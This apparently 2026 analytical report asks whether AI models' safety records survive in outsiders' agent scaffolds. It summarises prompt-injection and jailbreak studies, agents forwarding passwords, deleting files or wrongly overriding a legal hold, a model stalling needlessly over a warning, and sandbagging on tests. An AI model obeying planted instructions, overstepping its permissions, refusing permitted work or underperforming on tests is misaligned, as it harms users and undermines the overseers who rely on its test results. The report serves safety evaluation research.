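Money would not be much of an obstacle. At Claude Opus 4.5's price, sending one 8,000-token prompt every half hour costs about $700 a year, not counting the model's replies or the server. Andreessen's gift would have covered those prompts for about 70 years. The provider of a closed model could still shut down the agent's account, but an agent using an open-weight model would need only a host that accepted cryptocurrency and didn't ask who the customer was.

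## Does a model's safety record hold in someone else's scaffold?

Most published safety scores come from tests in which a model answers questions directly, but outsiders run the same model in their own scaffolds. During 2026, several research groups measured how much the scores changed in such scaffolds. Scaffolds that only reorganised the prompt made little difference on average, with one exception. Scaffolds that gave a model working tools and taught it to use them made a large difference. In OpenClaw, the rate of unsafe actions rose from almost nothing to between 7% and 23%.

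### Reorganising the prompt

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models the same questions with and without a scaffold and scored 60,112 answers. Three of the four tests were multiple choice. BBQ covers social stereotypes, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and a sycophancy test measures how often a model sides with a user who has stated an opinion. The fourth test, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing innocent ones that sound dangerous.

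Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews a draft answer, and the first copy can revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had fixed in advance as too small to matter. With map-reduce the figure was 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points. Dividing 1 by the drop gives the number of questions for each extra failure:

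1 / (0.759 − 0.686) = 1 / 0.073 ≈ 14

Running these questions through map-reduce would therefore produce about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 asked. The largest drop, from 83.5% to 64.2%, was on TruthfulQA, where an "unsafe" answer means a wrong one.

The averages also conceal large differences between models.

| Model | All tests, direct | Change with map-reduce | Sycophancy test, direct | Change with map-reduce |
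|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | No data | No data |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy test, the average change across five models was +0.4 points because Llama 4's gain cancelled out Opus 4.6's loss on the same questions, so the average was misleading for both models.

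The questions include a description of the user, and Gringras found a possible explanation in how the models split them up. Opus 4.6 carried the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions for 50% of the questions, and Llama 4 did so for 26%. Across all the models, the final answer sided with the user 75% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned these details and 60% when they didn't. This is only a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after seeing the results.

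On the refusal test, too, a better score can hide a worse failure. Average scores rose by 8.4 points with map-reduce, and three-quarters of the questions are innocent requests that a model should answer. But Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the unsafe requests when it received them directly and only 83.2% through map-reduce. For a developer worried about misuse, that drop matters more than the higher average.

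### The missing answer options

Map-reduce did so badly partly because its workers rarely received the answer options. The model turned a multiple-choice question into several open questions and sent those to the workers. The final call included the full question, but it had to match the workers' free-form answers to one of the options. Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs and found answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in no more than five of the prompts sent to any one of the three workers.

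Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and repeated 200 of the questions. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through ordinary map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 186, recovering about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, GPT-5.2 recovered 40% and Llama 4 recovered none. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss in some models, but the repaired prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and this instruction may have helped by itself.

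A small test of commercial-grade software supports the same explanation. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has a map-reduce scaffold in which the workers see the original question. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 4 percentage points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's. Four points is two questions, so LangChain's version may have done no harm.

Gringras also compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, and the format affected scores more than most of the scaffolds did. Models resisted sycophancy 33.7% of the time in multiple choice and 53.3% in open-ended answers. Scores on the bias and misconception tests were also about 5 points higher in open-ended answers. GPT-5.2 led on sycophancy in multiple choice, with 57% against 42% for Opus 4.6, but Opus led in open-ended answers, with 75% against 60%. A program marked the multiple-choice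 answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the difference in marking may explain part of the gap between formats.

Much of the map-reduce result therefore comes from one way of splitting questions, which a better-written scaffold can avoid. Someone who uses the faulty scaffold still gets worse answers. But the model's developer couldn't have found the fault by testing the model alone, and retraining the model would be an odd way to fix it.

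The ReAct result is easy to overinterpret. ReAct was the only one of the three scaffolds with tools, and these were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt itself. The models used a tool in only 24% of the recorded ReAct runs. In the rest, the scaffold called the model once and took its answer. No model could send an email, delete a file or look anything up online. Gringras acknowledges that the near-zero effect may not apply to scaffolds that retrieve outside material. The finding is good evidence that a different prompt layout usually does little harm on average, but it doesn't show what happens when an outsider connects the model to an inbox.

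### Adding the means to act

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to what outsiders build. It gave agents 44 office tasks in working imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive, which the researchers built and checked against recorded responses from the real services. Twenty tasks were ordinary jobs, and the other 24 each offered a way to do harm, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider or deleting protected emails.

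The researchers scored each run by comparing the services' databases before and after it, so an agent got no credit for claiming to have done something. A harmful change that couldn't be undone earned a negative score, and doing nothing earned zero. The unsafe action rate is the share of runs on the 24 risky tasks that scored below zero.

Six models were tested in OpenClaw with and without two additions: a set of skills explaining how to operate each service, and a coordinating prompt with ten rules. Five of the rules were about safety, such as ignoring instructions found inside documents, and five were about doing the job thoroughly. Without the additions, the models completed 0–8% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 0–4% of the risky runs. With both, they completed 39–63% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7–23% of the risky runs.

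| Model in OpenClaw, with both additions | Ordinary tasks completed | Risky tasks: unsafe action | Risky tasks: completed safely | Unsafe share of these two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% | 32% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% | 47% |

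Before the additions, Opus 4.6 took no unsafe actions in any run, but it also completed no tasks. Between 39% and 65% of the runs without additions ended within three steps, usually because the agent didn't know how to operate the services. Li and colleagues describe such a record as "safe because unable". A tester who saw only those runs could have reported that Opus was safe in OpenClaw, and a user could have invalidated that report by installing a few instruction files.

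The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, does a little better at separating how capable a model is from how safely it acts. Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite had the same unsafe action rate, but Opus completed almost twice as many of the risky tasks safely. When Flash-Lite got far enough to produce a clear result, that result was harmful nearly half the time.

These figures are too imprecise to rank the models. Each rests on 24 tasks, repeated five times. The 95% interval runs from 8% to 40% for Opus and from 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4. The rise from the starting level is clear for four of the six models, but for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's low rate also reflects some pointless caution. In OpenClaw it refused to continue in 39 runs after a warning that authentication was off, but in Codex it carried on after the same warning.

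The safety rules in the coordinating prompt helped in only some combinations of model and scaffold. Li and colleagues tested six combinations, both with skills alone and with skills plus the prompt. Adding the prompt lowered the unsafe action rate in four of them, for example from 21% to 13% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. In OpenClaw, the same model's rate went from 9% to 13%, a difference well within the margin of error. A rule to ignore planted instructions backfired when Sonnet 4.6 found a note from the legal department saying not to change some contracts yet, classified the note as planted, and changed all five contracts.

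A model can act less safely in its developer's own scaffold than in someone else's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 33% of runs in Gemini CLI, Google's scaffold, and in 23% in OpenClaw. With skills but no coordinating prompt, the rates were 48% and 18%, a gap too large to dismiss as noise. The researchers read the source code of both programs and attributed the difference to their defaults. Gemini CLI has a safety checker that allows every command if it is switched off or fails to start, while the OpenClaw they describe allowed only six commands without approval. They didn't rerun the tasks with Gemini CLI's default changed, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The OpenClaw they describe is also stricter than the current standard installation, which runs commands without approval. With both skills and a coordinating prompt, the rates in Claude Code and Codex were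 within 3 points of OpenClaw's.

The rate of unsafe actions was about 10 points higher in tasks that needed several services than in tasks that needed only one. One would expect this if tools that are harmless separately become dangerous together, but the multi-service tasks were also more complicated.

The researchers designed the risky tasks to tempt agents into mistakes, so the 7–23% range is not an estimate of the accident rate in real offices. They also wrote the coordinating prompt after studying failures on largely the same tasks, so the additions would probably help less with unfamiliar work. Neither caveat weakens the comparison between equipped and unequipped agents much, because both faced the same temptations.

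### Instructions planted by strangers

Some of the risky tasks in ClawsBench involved prompt injection, which is the sole subject of *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 120 cases set in imitation workplaces, from a clinic to a law firm, and hid hostile text in a skill, an email or a web page that the agent would come across while working. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully carried out the harmful action. They ran each case three times and reported the majority result.

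The choice of model matters within a single scaffold. In OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. Sonnet never forwarded passwords or destroyed files, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

Wei and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4.6 in two more scaffolds. The attacks succeeded in 45.8% of cases in NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, and in 48.6% in Nanobot, a smaller program. They conclude that the choice of scaffold alone moved the rate by 8.6 points, but the published numbers don't support such a firm conclusion.

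The three rates may not be comparable, because OpenClaw's seems to be based on a different number of cases from the other two, or a different way of counting them. OpenClaw's rates of 55%, 45% and 20% match 22, 18 and 8 of the 40 cases for each kind of hiding place. Nanobot's rate for web pages was 33.3%, which is impossible with 40 cases, since 13 would give 32.5% and 14 would give 35%. All the figures for Nanobot and NemoClaw fit 24 cases of each kind, or 72 in total. They would also fit 40 cases of each kind if the researchers had counted every run separately instead of taking the majority result of each case's three runs. The second explanation seems more likely, because the reported total of 2,520 runs equals 120 cases run three times in each of seven combinations of model and scaffold. But majority voting changes the rate, since an attack that works 40% of the time succeeds in a majority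 of three runs only 35% of the time.

The gap could also be noise. If Nanobot's rate rests on 72 cases, an approximate 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

8.6 ± 196 × √(0.400 × 0.600 / 120 + 0.486 × 0.514 / 72) ≈ 8.6 ± 14.5

or from about −6 to +23. With 120 cases in each scaffold, the interval would still run from about −4 to +21. Comparing the results case by case might narrow it, but the averages alone can't show which scaffold was safer for Sonnet.

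Attacks on agents may succeed more often in longer conversations. On a sample of eight cases, the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw rose from 50% in conversations of 10 turns to 77.5% in conversations of 64 turns. The sample is tiny, but GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. Agents that outsiders leave running for days may therefore face worse conditions than any short test covers.

Better evidence on scaffolds came in October from *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for no more than 1% of the attacks in two older tests of tool-using agents. When running in OpenClaw, they fell for 65% and 62% of one group of attacks in the paper's new test, RedClaw-Bench. The researchers ran the same 150 attacks in four other outside scaffolds.

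| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 64.7% | 62.0% | 54.7% |
| Nanobot | 52.7% | 56.7% | 69.3% |
| NemoClaw | 37.3% | 60.0% | Not tested |
| ZeroClaw | 11.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| SeClaw | 9.3% | 6.0% | 16.7% |

With 150 cases in each cell, the gap between 64.7% and 9.3% for GPT-5.4 is much larger than chance would explain. The table also shows that a scaffold's effect on safety depends on the model, so a scaffold can't be given a single safety rating. Moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot made GPT-5.4 about 12 points safer and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 15 points less safe. NemoClaw protected GPT-5.4 considerably but Sonnet 4.5 hardly at all.

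Some of the safety came from agents completing less work. GPT-5.4 completed 76% of its users' legitimate tasks in OpenClaw but only 39% in SeClaw, which is built for security. The size of this trade-off varies. Sonnet 4.5 completed about 75% in ZeroClaw, almost the same as in OpenClaw, while falling for less than a third as many attacks. But in another part of the test, where the agent's own files already contained hostile instructions, its completion rate was 17 points lower in ZeroClaw.

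The contrast with the older tests is smaller than it looks, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on a trial agent, a DeepSeek model running in OpenClaw. That selection raises the success rate, especially in OpenClaw, so 65% is not an estimate of how often a typical attack works. But the selection can't explain why the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini moved in opposite directions between OpenClaw and Nanobot, since neither model was used to choose the attacks.

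### Predicting a new combination

The small effects in Gringras's study and the large ones in ClawsBench are compatible. An agent does harm only if it gets far enough to do something harmful and then does it, so roughly

P(harm) = P(able to act) × P(unsafe, given able)

Gringras's scaffolds did not change the first term, because the models had nothing to act on. The skills in ClawsBench raised it from near zero, and harm rose with it, although the models were the same. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a test in which agents edit files over several turns, found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Moving Anthropic's Haiku model from the researchers' own scaffold to Claude Code raised the share of legitimate changes it made from 65.0% to 70.9%, and the share of unsafe ones from 19.2% to 23.7%. GPT-5.3 Codex looked very safe in one scaffold, mainly because it rarely changed anything there.

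A scaffold can change how readily a model refuses harmful requests, so a developer's tests of the model alone may not show how it will behave in someone else's scaffold. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on harmful requests, both alone and in five scaffolds built for scientific work. An automated attacker that adapted its approach as it went got GPT-5.5 to comply with 2% of the requests when the model ran alone and 38–60% in the scaffolds. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 2% and 8–30%. With single requests, however, one of the scaffolds did no worse than the plain model, so a developer that tried only single requests in that scaffold would have concluded that the model's refusals carried over.

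A poor safety record may be more likely than a good one to hold in other scaffolds. In *Boiling the Frog*, a Gemini model failed 92.9% of the time in the researchers' scaffold and 91.0% in each of OpenClaw and Hermes, another open agent program. A model that fails this often has little resistance for a scaffold to weaken, although a scaffold that blocked dangerous actions could still have helped.

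Averaging many tests into one number doesn't solve the problem. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a composite score at 0.25, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That estimate is too uncertain for the score to justify releasing a model or holding it back.

Even the ranking of models by safety can change from one scaffold to another. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold and found that changing the scaffold could more than quadruple the success rate of attacks on the same model. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. A business that chose GLM-5.2 for its Nanobot results and ran it in OpenClaw would not have the safest model, even though those results were accurate.

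## Can a developer test for tools that do not exist yet?

A developer can't test its model in every scaffold that outsiders will write, but it can use the strongest scaffold it can find. Testers call this elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. The developer can then treat the model as dangerous while its score is still some way below the danger line. This gap, called a safety margin or buffer, leaves room for whatever outsiders add after the test.

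### How long a test result lasts

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 40 on a hacking test would be too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Its new model scores 30 in the best scaffold available today, and better outside scaffolds add 2 points a month to what the same model can score. The model then reaches the line after

T = (40 − 30) / 2 = 5 months

The safeguards have to be working by then, so the developer must retest earlier. If it retests every r months and needs a months to put safeguards in place, it should act on any score above

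alert level = 40 − 2 × (r + a)

With a retest every three months and one month to respond, the alert level is 32. Today's score of 30 is below that, so it passes. The next test gives 36, which triggers the response. The safeguards are ready a month later, when the best outside agent scores 38. The table shows other retest intervals with the same one-month response time.

| Time between tests | Margin needed | Alert level | Today's score of 30 |
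|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 points | 36 | Passes |
| 3 months | 8 points | 32 | Passes |
| 6 months | 14 points | 26 | Needs safeguards now |
| 12 months | 26 points | 14 | Needs safeguards now |

The weak point in this calculation is the rate of 2 points a month. At 4 points a month, the test result stays valid for only two and a half months, so testing every three months is too late. An average can also hide a jump. If one new tool adds 12 points in the first month and nothing improves for the next five, the average is still 2 points a month, but the model crosses the line in the first month.

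The calculation also assumes that the developer can act on a bad retest, as it can with a closed model by restricting access. If the model is open-weight, the developer can use a retest to learn what downloaded copies can already do but can't restrict them, so the original margin has to cover every improvement that anyone will ever make.

### How much do scaffolds add?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains. They collected published results on techniques that people apply after a model's main training, including tools, prompting methods and agent scaffolds. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement:

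compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what a model without the technique would need to match its improved score. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. They were also cheap, and any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that has a model try several possible actions at each step, rate them and reflect on failures. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's score by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS used about 80 times as much computing power per answer, which would be expensive in a mass-market product but affordable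 for someone who needs only one good answer.

These figures probably overstate the gain from a typical scaffold. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. A gain can also look enormous simply because extra training hardly helps on the test used. One estimate for LATS, of about 400, was based on two data points. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns, so two techniques with gains of 10 each probably won't give 100 together.

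More recent measurements look very different. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, normally uses two simple scaffolds. One is ReAct, which Gringras also tested. The other is Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Critics suspected that models scored lower with these scaffolds than with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models.

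METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with METR's earlier results for Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To see whether any difference could be due to chance, the researcher repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's scaffold may have been slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Less formal checks on earlier models had also found no major improvement.

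The two sets of results disagree mainly because Davidson and colleagues mostly compared a model that had some aid with one that had none, whereas METR compared one good scaffold with another. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps much more than later giving it a better calculator. The large jump in ClawsBench fits this explanation, since its agents also started with almost no help. The models had also changed. Step-by-step reasoning counted as an add-on in 2023, with a gain above 9 on many tests, but developers have since trained models to do it by default.

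If a developer already tests with a competent scaffold, a few more months of refinement by outsiders may add little, at least on tasks like METR's. A new kind of tool could still add a lot at once. In that case, "2 points a month" would describe the gains poorly, and the developer might do better to base its margin on the largest single jump it has seen.

METR's result is limited evidence that the margin is small. The researcher thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version trained for coding, might work much better in Codex than GPT-5 does, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. Missing a doubling would be a serious error in a safety test. Claude Code and Codex are also built for a person who keeps checking in, and METR's tasks have no such person. "The strongest scaffold" may also differ between models. In METR's preliminary data, Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better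 in Triframe.

Small faults can lower a score, too. METR's scoring program initially rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The researcher found this by reading runs in which Claude Code or Codex had done suspiciously badly. In a test for dangerous skills, the same bug would have made the model look safer, and a developer pleased with a low score has less reason to look for mistakes in the test.

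A margin is also only useful if the test can still measure the model accurately, because testers who don't know whether a model scores 30 or 45 can't say how far it is from 40. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR researcher agreed that the organisation had too few long tasks and could no longer measure the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 accurately.

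### What a margin does not cover

Even a generous margin only helps account for gains in capability. New tools can also make a model behave very differently without making it any more capable.

Lobstar Wilde, the trading bot that sent a stranger its entire holdings, is a clear case. The model would have passed any test of whether it could transfer tokens, both before and after the accident. A developer could have set the danger threshold on its hacking test at 40, 30 or 10 without catching the problem. To catch it, someone would have had to think of testing what the bot does when its scaffold loses the record of its balance.

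Testers can put limits on bad behaviour, but only for situations like those they tried. If a model does nothing harmful in n independent runs, the true rate of harm is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / n

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, provided later runs come from the same mixture of tasks and tools. If the developer tested the agent with a calendar and a user then gives it a wallet, those runs provide very little evidence about how it will use the wallet, and 3,000 clean runs with the calendar wouldn't help much.

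Elicitation is easier in this respect because testers are trying to raise a score, and their best result so far is a minimum for what the model can do. When they test behaviour, they first have to guess what might go wrong. It is also hard to predict whether changing the agent framework will make a model more or less safe. In the RedClaw-Bench tests, moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot made one model safer and another less safe.

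In METR's comparison, the time horizons hardly changed, but the researcher noticed some odd conduct in the companies' scaffolds. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one task that allowed only a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of them on an automated script that didn't print the results. METR gives no matching counts for its own scaffolds, so these examples don't prove that Claude Code or Codex caused the behaviour, but an overall score can hide behaviour of this kind. Wasting queries in a test does no harm, but the same habit could be expensive if each query were a payment.

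A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model that responds to tests significantly differently from how it performs under real conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if testers measuring capability can't overcome sandbagging, they should use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. Behaviour has no equally simple fallback, because a cautious estimate would have to assume that the model might act very badly with an unknown tool.

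### What developers promise

OpenAI's framework follows the first half of the method closely. The company says it tests for the skills an attacker could extract, using the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses and the "best presently-available scaffolds". Because scaffolds keep improving, it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge later. It also promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". The framework gives no estimate of how many points better scaffolds could add to a score or how many months a result stays valid, so outsiders can't work out when a result expires.

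OpenAI also promises to apply the framework again after a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. Most of these changes are OpenAI's own decisions. If an outside developer gives the model an inbox and a timer, OpenAI has not changed its deployment. On the most natural reading, the rule then doesn't require a new test.

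A better protection against future tools is to define danger levels by what a model could do with suitable equipment, as OpenAI does for some of its levels. In biology, a model can reach "Critical", the higher of two levels, if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat once somebody connected it to such equipment. A developer therefore can't keep a model below that level just by leaving the equipment out of the test. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to hacking in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* places the Astra model at the Critical level because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. That judgement still holds if an outsider later supplies those tools. This approach covers only harms that somebody has already imagined in enough detail to write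 down.

Google comes closest to the worked example above. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) describes "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google says it tries to use suitable scaffolding and computing power to assess the systems that people "will likely" produce with the model, a broader aim than testing only its own products. If fast progress makes the safety buffer look inadequate, Google may test more often or change the thresholds.

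When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google first analyses how close it is to the dangerous level, and may then respond by moving the threshold. That could be reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious. In the worked example, though, raising the alert level from 32 to 35 would leave a model scoring 35 only two and a half months from the dangerous level, with the next test three months away.

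Google also decides when to run a new assessment based mainly on the model. It fully assesses a new model before its first external release, and does so again for a later version if that version is materially more capable and this could undermine the case for release. It doesn't list a much better outside scaffold around an unchanged model as a reason to reassess, although it says it also learns from monitoring after release. Google accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and that this calls for conservative tests. The exception is AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder than Google.

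Anthropic gave its margin numbers at an early stage. According to Davidson and colleagues, its 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed at least half the tasks. Ten per cent sounds strict, but somebody who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

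Part of this margin therefore covers what a patient user could do on the day of the test, which leaves less for future scaffolds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on risk reports, including rules for their timing and for external review.

OpenAI and Google do not specify in these commitments which scaffolds they will use, and neither company's account of its testing method names OpenClaw or any other outside program that testers must try. A developer could satisfy "best available" with its own scaffold, and METR's results suggest that this is often good enough to measure skill at software tasks. Testing this way is less reliable for predicting behaviour, because outside scaffolds have different permissions, memories and default settings.

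The reports on individual models partly separate the two questions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on elicitation for hacking and for harmful manipulation. A separate assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, covers cheating and overreach. Reporting these separately makes sense because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other.

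For some dangers, there is no margin left. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is treating all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "High" in both hacking and biology, the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release. It no longer matters how many months of scaffold improvements would take these models to that level, and the safeguards have to work in the scaffolds people use. None of the three had reached "High" for speeding up AI research, so a margin could still be useful there.

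Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that new abilities emerging at each level make it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation. The guidelines concern training, where OpenAI controls the tools, and a safety case for a model in outsiders' scaffolds would be harder to make.

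### Training a model for unfamiliar tools

Perhaps developers should spend less time anticipating new tools and more time training models to behave well with any tool. A list of tested tools goes out of date as soon as somebody publishes another tool, but a habit such as asking before doing anything irreversible could apply to an inbox, a wallet or a device that nobody has invented yet.

OpenAI's framework helps explain why this idea is attractive. It lists five kinds of claim that a developer might make to show that a model won't cause severe harm of its own accord. The table summarises these claims and applies them to an agent that somebody else has built.

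| Claim about the model | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|
| It can't carry out the harmful task alone | A better scaffold may let it finish the task |
| It applies human values in novel settings | New tools create settings that nobody tested |
| It follows instructions, which rule out harm | The outsider writes many of the instructions |
| People and other AI systems oversee its actions | The outsider decides who watches what the tools do |
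| It lacks the permissions it would need | The outsider grants the permissions |

Only the second claim is directly about unfamiliar situations. If it were true of a model, an outsider could add a lot to that model without causing it to act dangerously on its own initiative. But OpenAI lists the claim as something a developer might show, and the framework itself contains no evidence that it holds for any model.

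Some other evidence is encouraging. In CLAWSAFETY, planted instructions succeeded much less often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 than against GPT-5.1 when both ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wrote. Something about Sonnet, quite possibly its training, carried over to an outsider's scaffold. But GPT-5.5's refusals held up badly against an adaptive attacker in scaffolds built for science.

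METR's odd examples both support and weaken the proposal. GPT-5's offers of help to a user who wasn't there suggest that habits from training carry over to new surroundings, as the proposal requires, but also that they carry over when they no longer make sense. The researcher suspects that having no user to talk to took the model outside the conditions it was trained for.

A more direct experiment would divide tools into two groups. A developer would train a model to act safely with the first group, then test it on the second against an otherwise identical model without that training. Neither model would have seen the second group before. The testers would have to count completed tasks as well as harmful actions, because a model that had only learned to avoid unfamiliar tools would otherwise look safe. No published experiment of this kind appears to have settled the question. Even if the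 training carried over to unseen email and calendar tools, that would be only moderate evidence that it would carry over to wallets.

Even a well-behaved model can cause harm if it misunderstands a tool. The winner of the Freysa game got the model to give away its money by misleading it about what a function did. A model that always asks for approval before an irreversible action has to identify which actions are irreversible, and with a new tool it relies mostly on the tool author's description. Training might make a model treat vague descriptions with caution or try a small payment first, but it can't supply a fact about the tool that the author left out.

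## Who has to test the finished agent?

Somebody could test each agent once its parts are in one place, but for most agents nobody has to. Suppose a small company runs a Claude model in OpenClaw, adds an email tool from GitHub and a skill for chasing unpaid invoices, and connects everything to its accounts. Anthropic has tested the model, the OpenClaw Foundation has tested the program, and the tool's author has presumably checked that it sends email. Only the company has all the parts together, and its only test may be to ask the agent to chase one invoice and see what happens.

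Good test results for each part of an agent are only weak evidence that the whole agent is safe. OpenClaw-type agents read untrusted material, keep working without asking, accept extensions and hold real permissions. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that each of these properties is manageable alone and that the danger comes from combining them. The paper includes no experiments, but RedClaw-Bench gives its argument some support, because the same model was far safer in some scaffolds than in others.

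### What the builders of agents publish

For the AI Agent Index, which came out in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues used public information to fill in 45 fields about each of 30 agents. They didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of them sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 across all the agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these, or 56%. They found none for only 92 of the other 1,110 fields, or 8%, so companies evidently can document an agent when they want to. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot each had information in only one.

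Only four agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself, not just its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The company that built each of these agents had also trained its model. Nearly all the other agents also ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their builders could cite the developer's report on the model, but none had published an equivalent for the agent they had built around it.

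At HubSpot, for example, customers assemble their own agents from templates, and testing is divided among three parties. OpenAI tests the models. HubSpot hired a security company to try to break into its platform, but published neither the method nor the results. Customers are responsible for checking the agents they build, which can run without approval whenever a database record changes.

A field may be blank because the company tested its agent but kept the results private. The Index also leaves out development frameworks, which take engineering skill to turn into agents, so it provides little information about the agents hobbyists build. Documentation for those agents is probably worse, because hobbyists have no customers asking for it.

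### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's information service on the law, an agent usually consists of a general-purpose model inside a larger AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. Each party's testing duties depend on its role.

| Role | Example | Main duty that bears on testing | Applies from |
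|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | OpenAI or Anthropic | For the riskiest models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, including those from use in agents | August 2025 |
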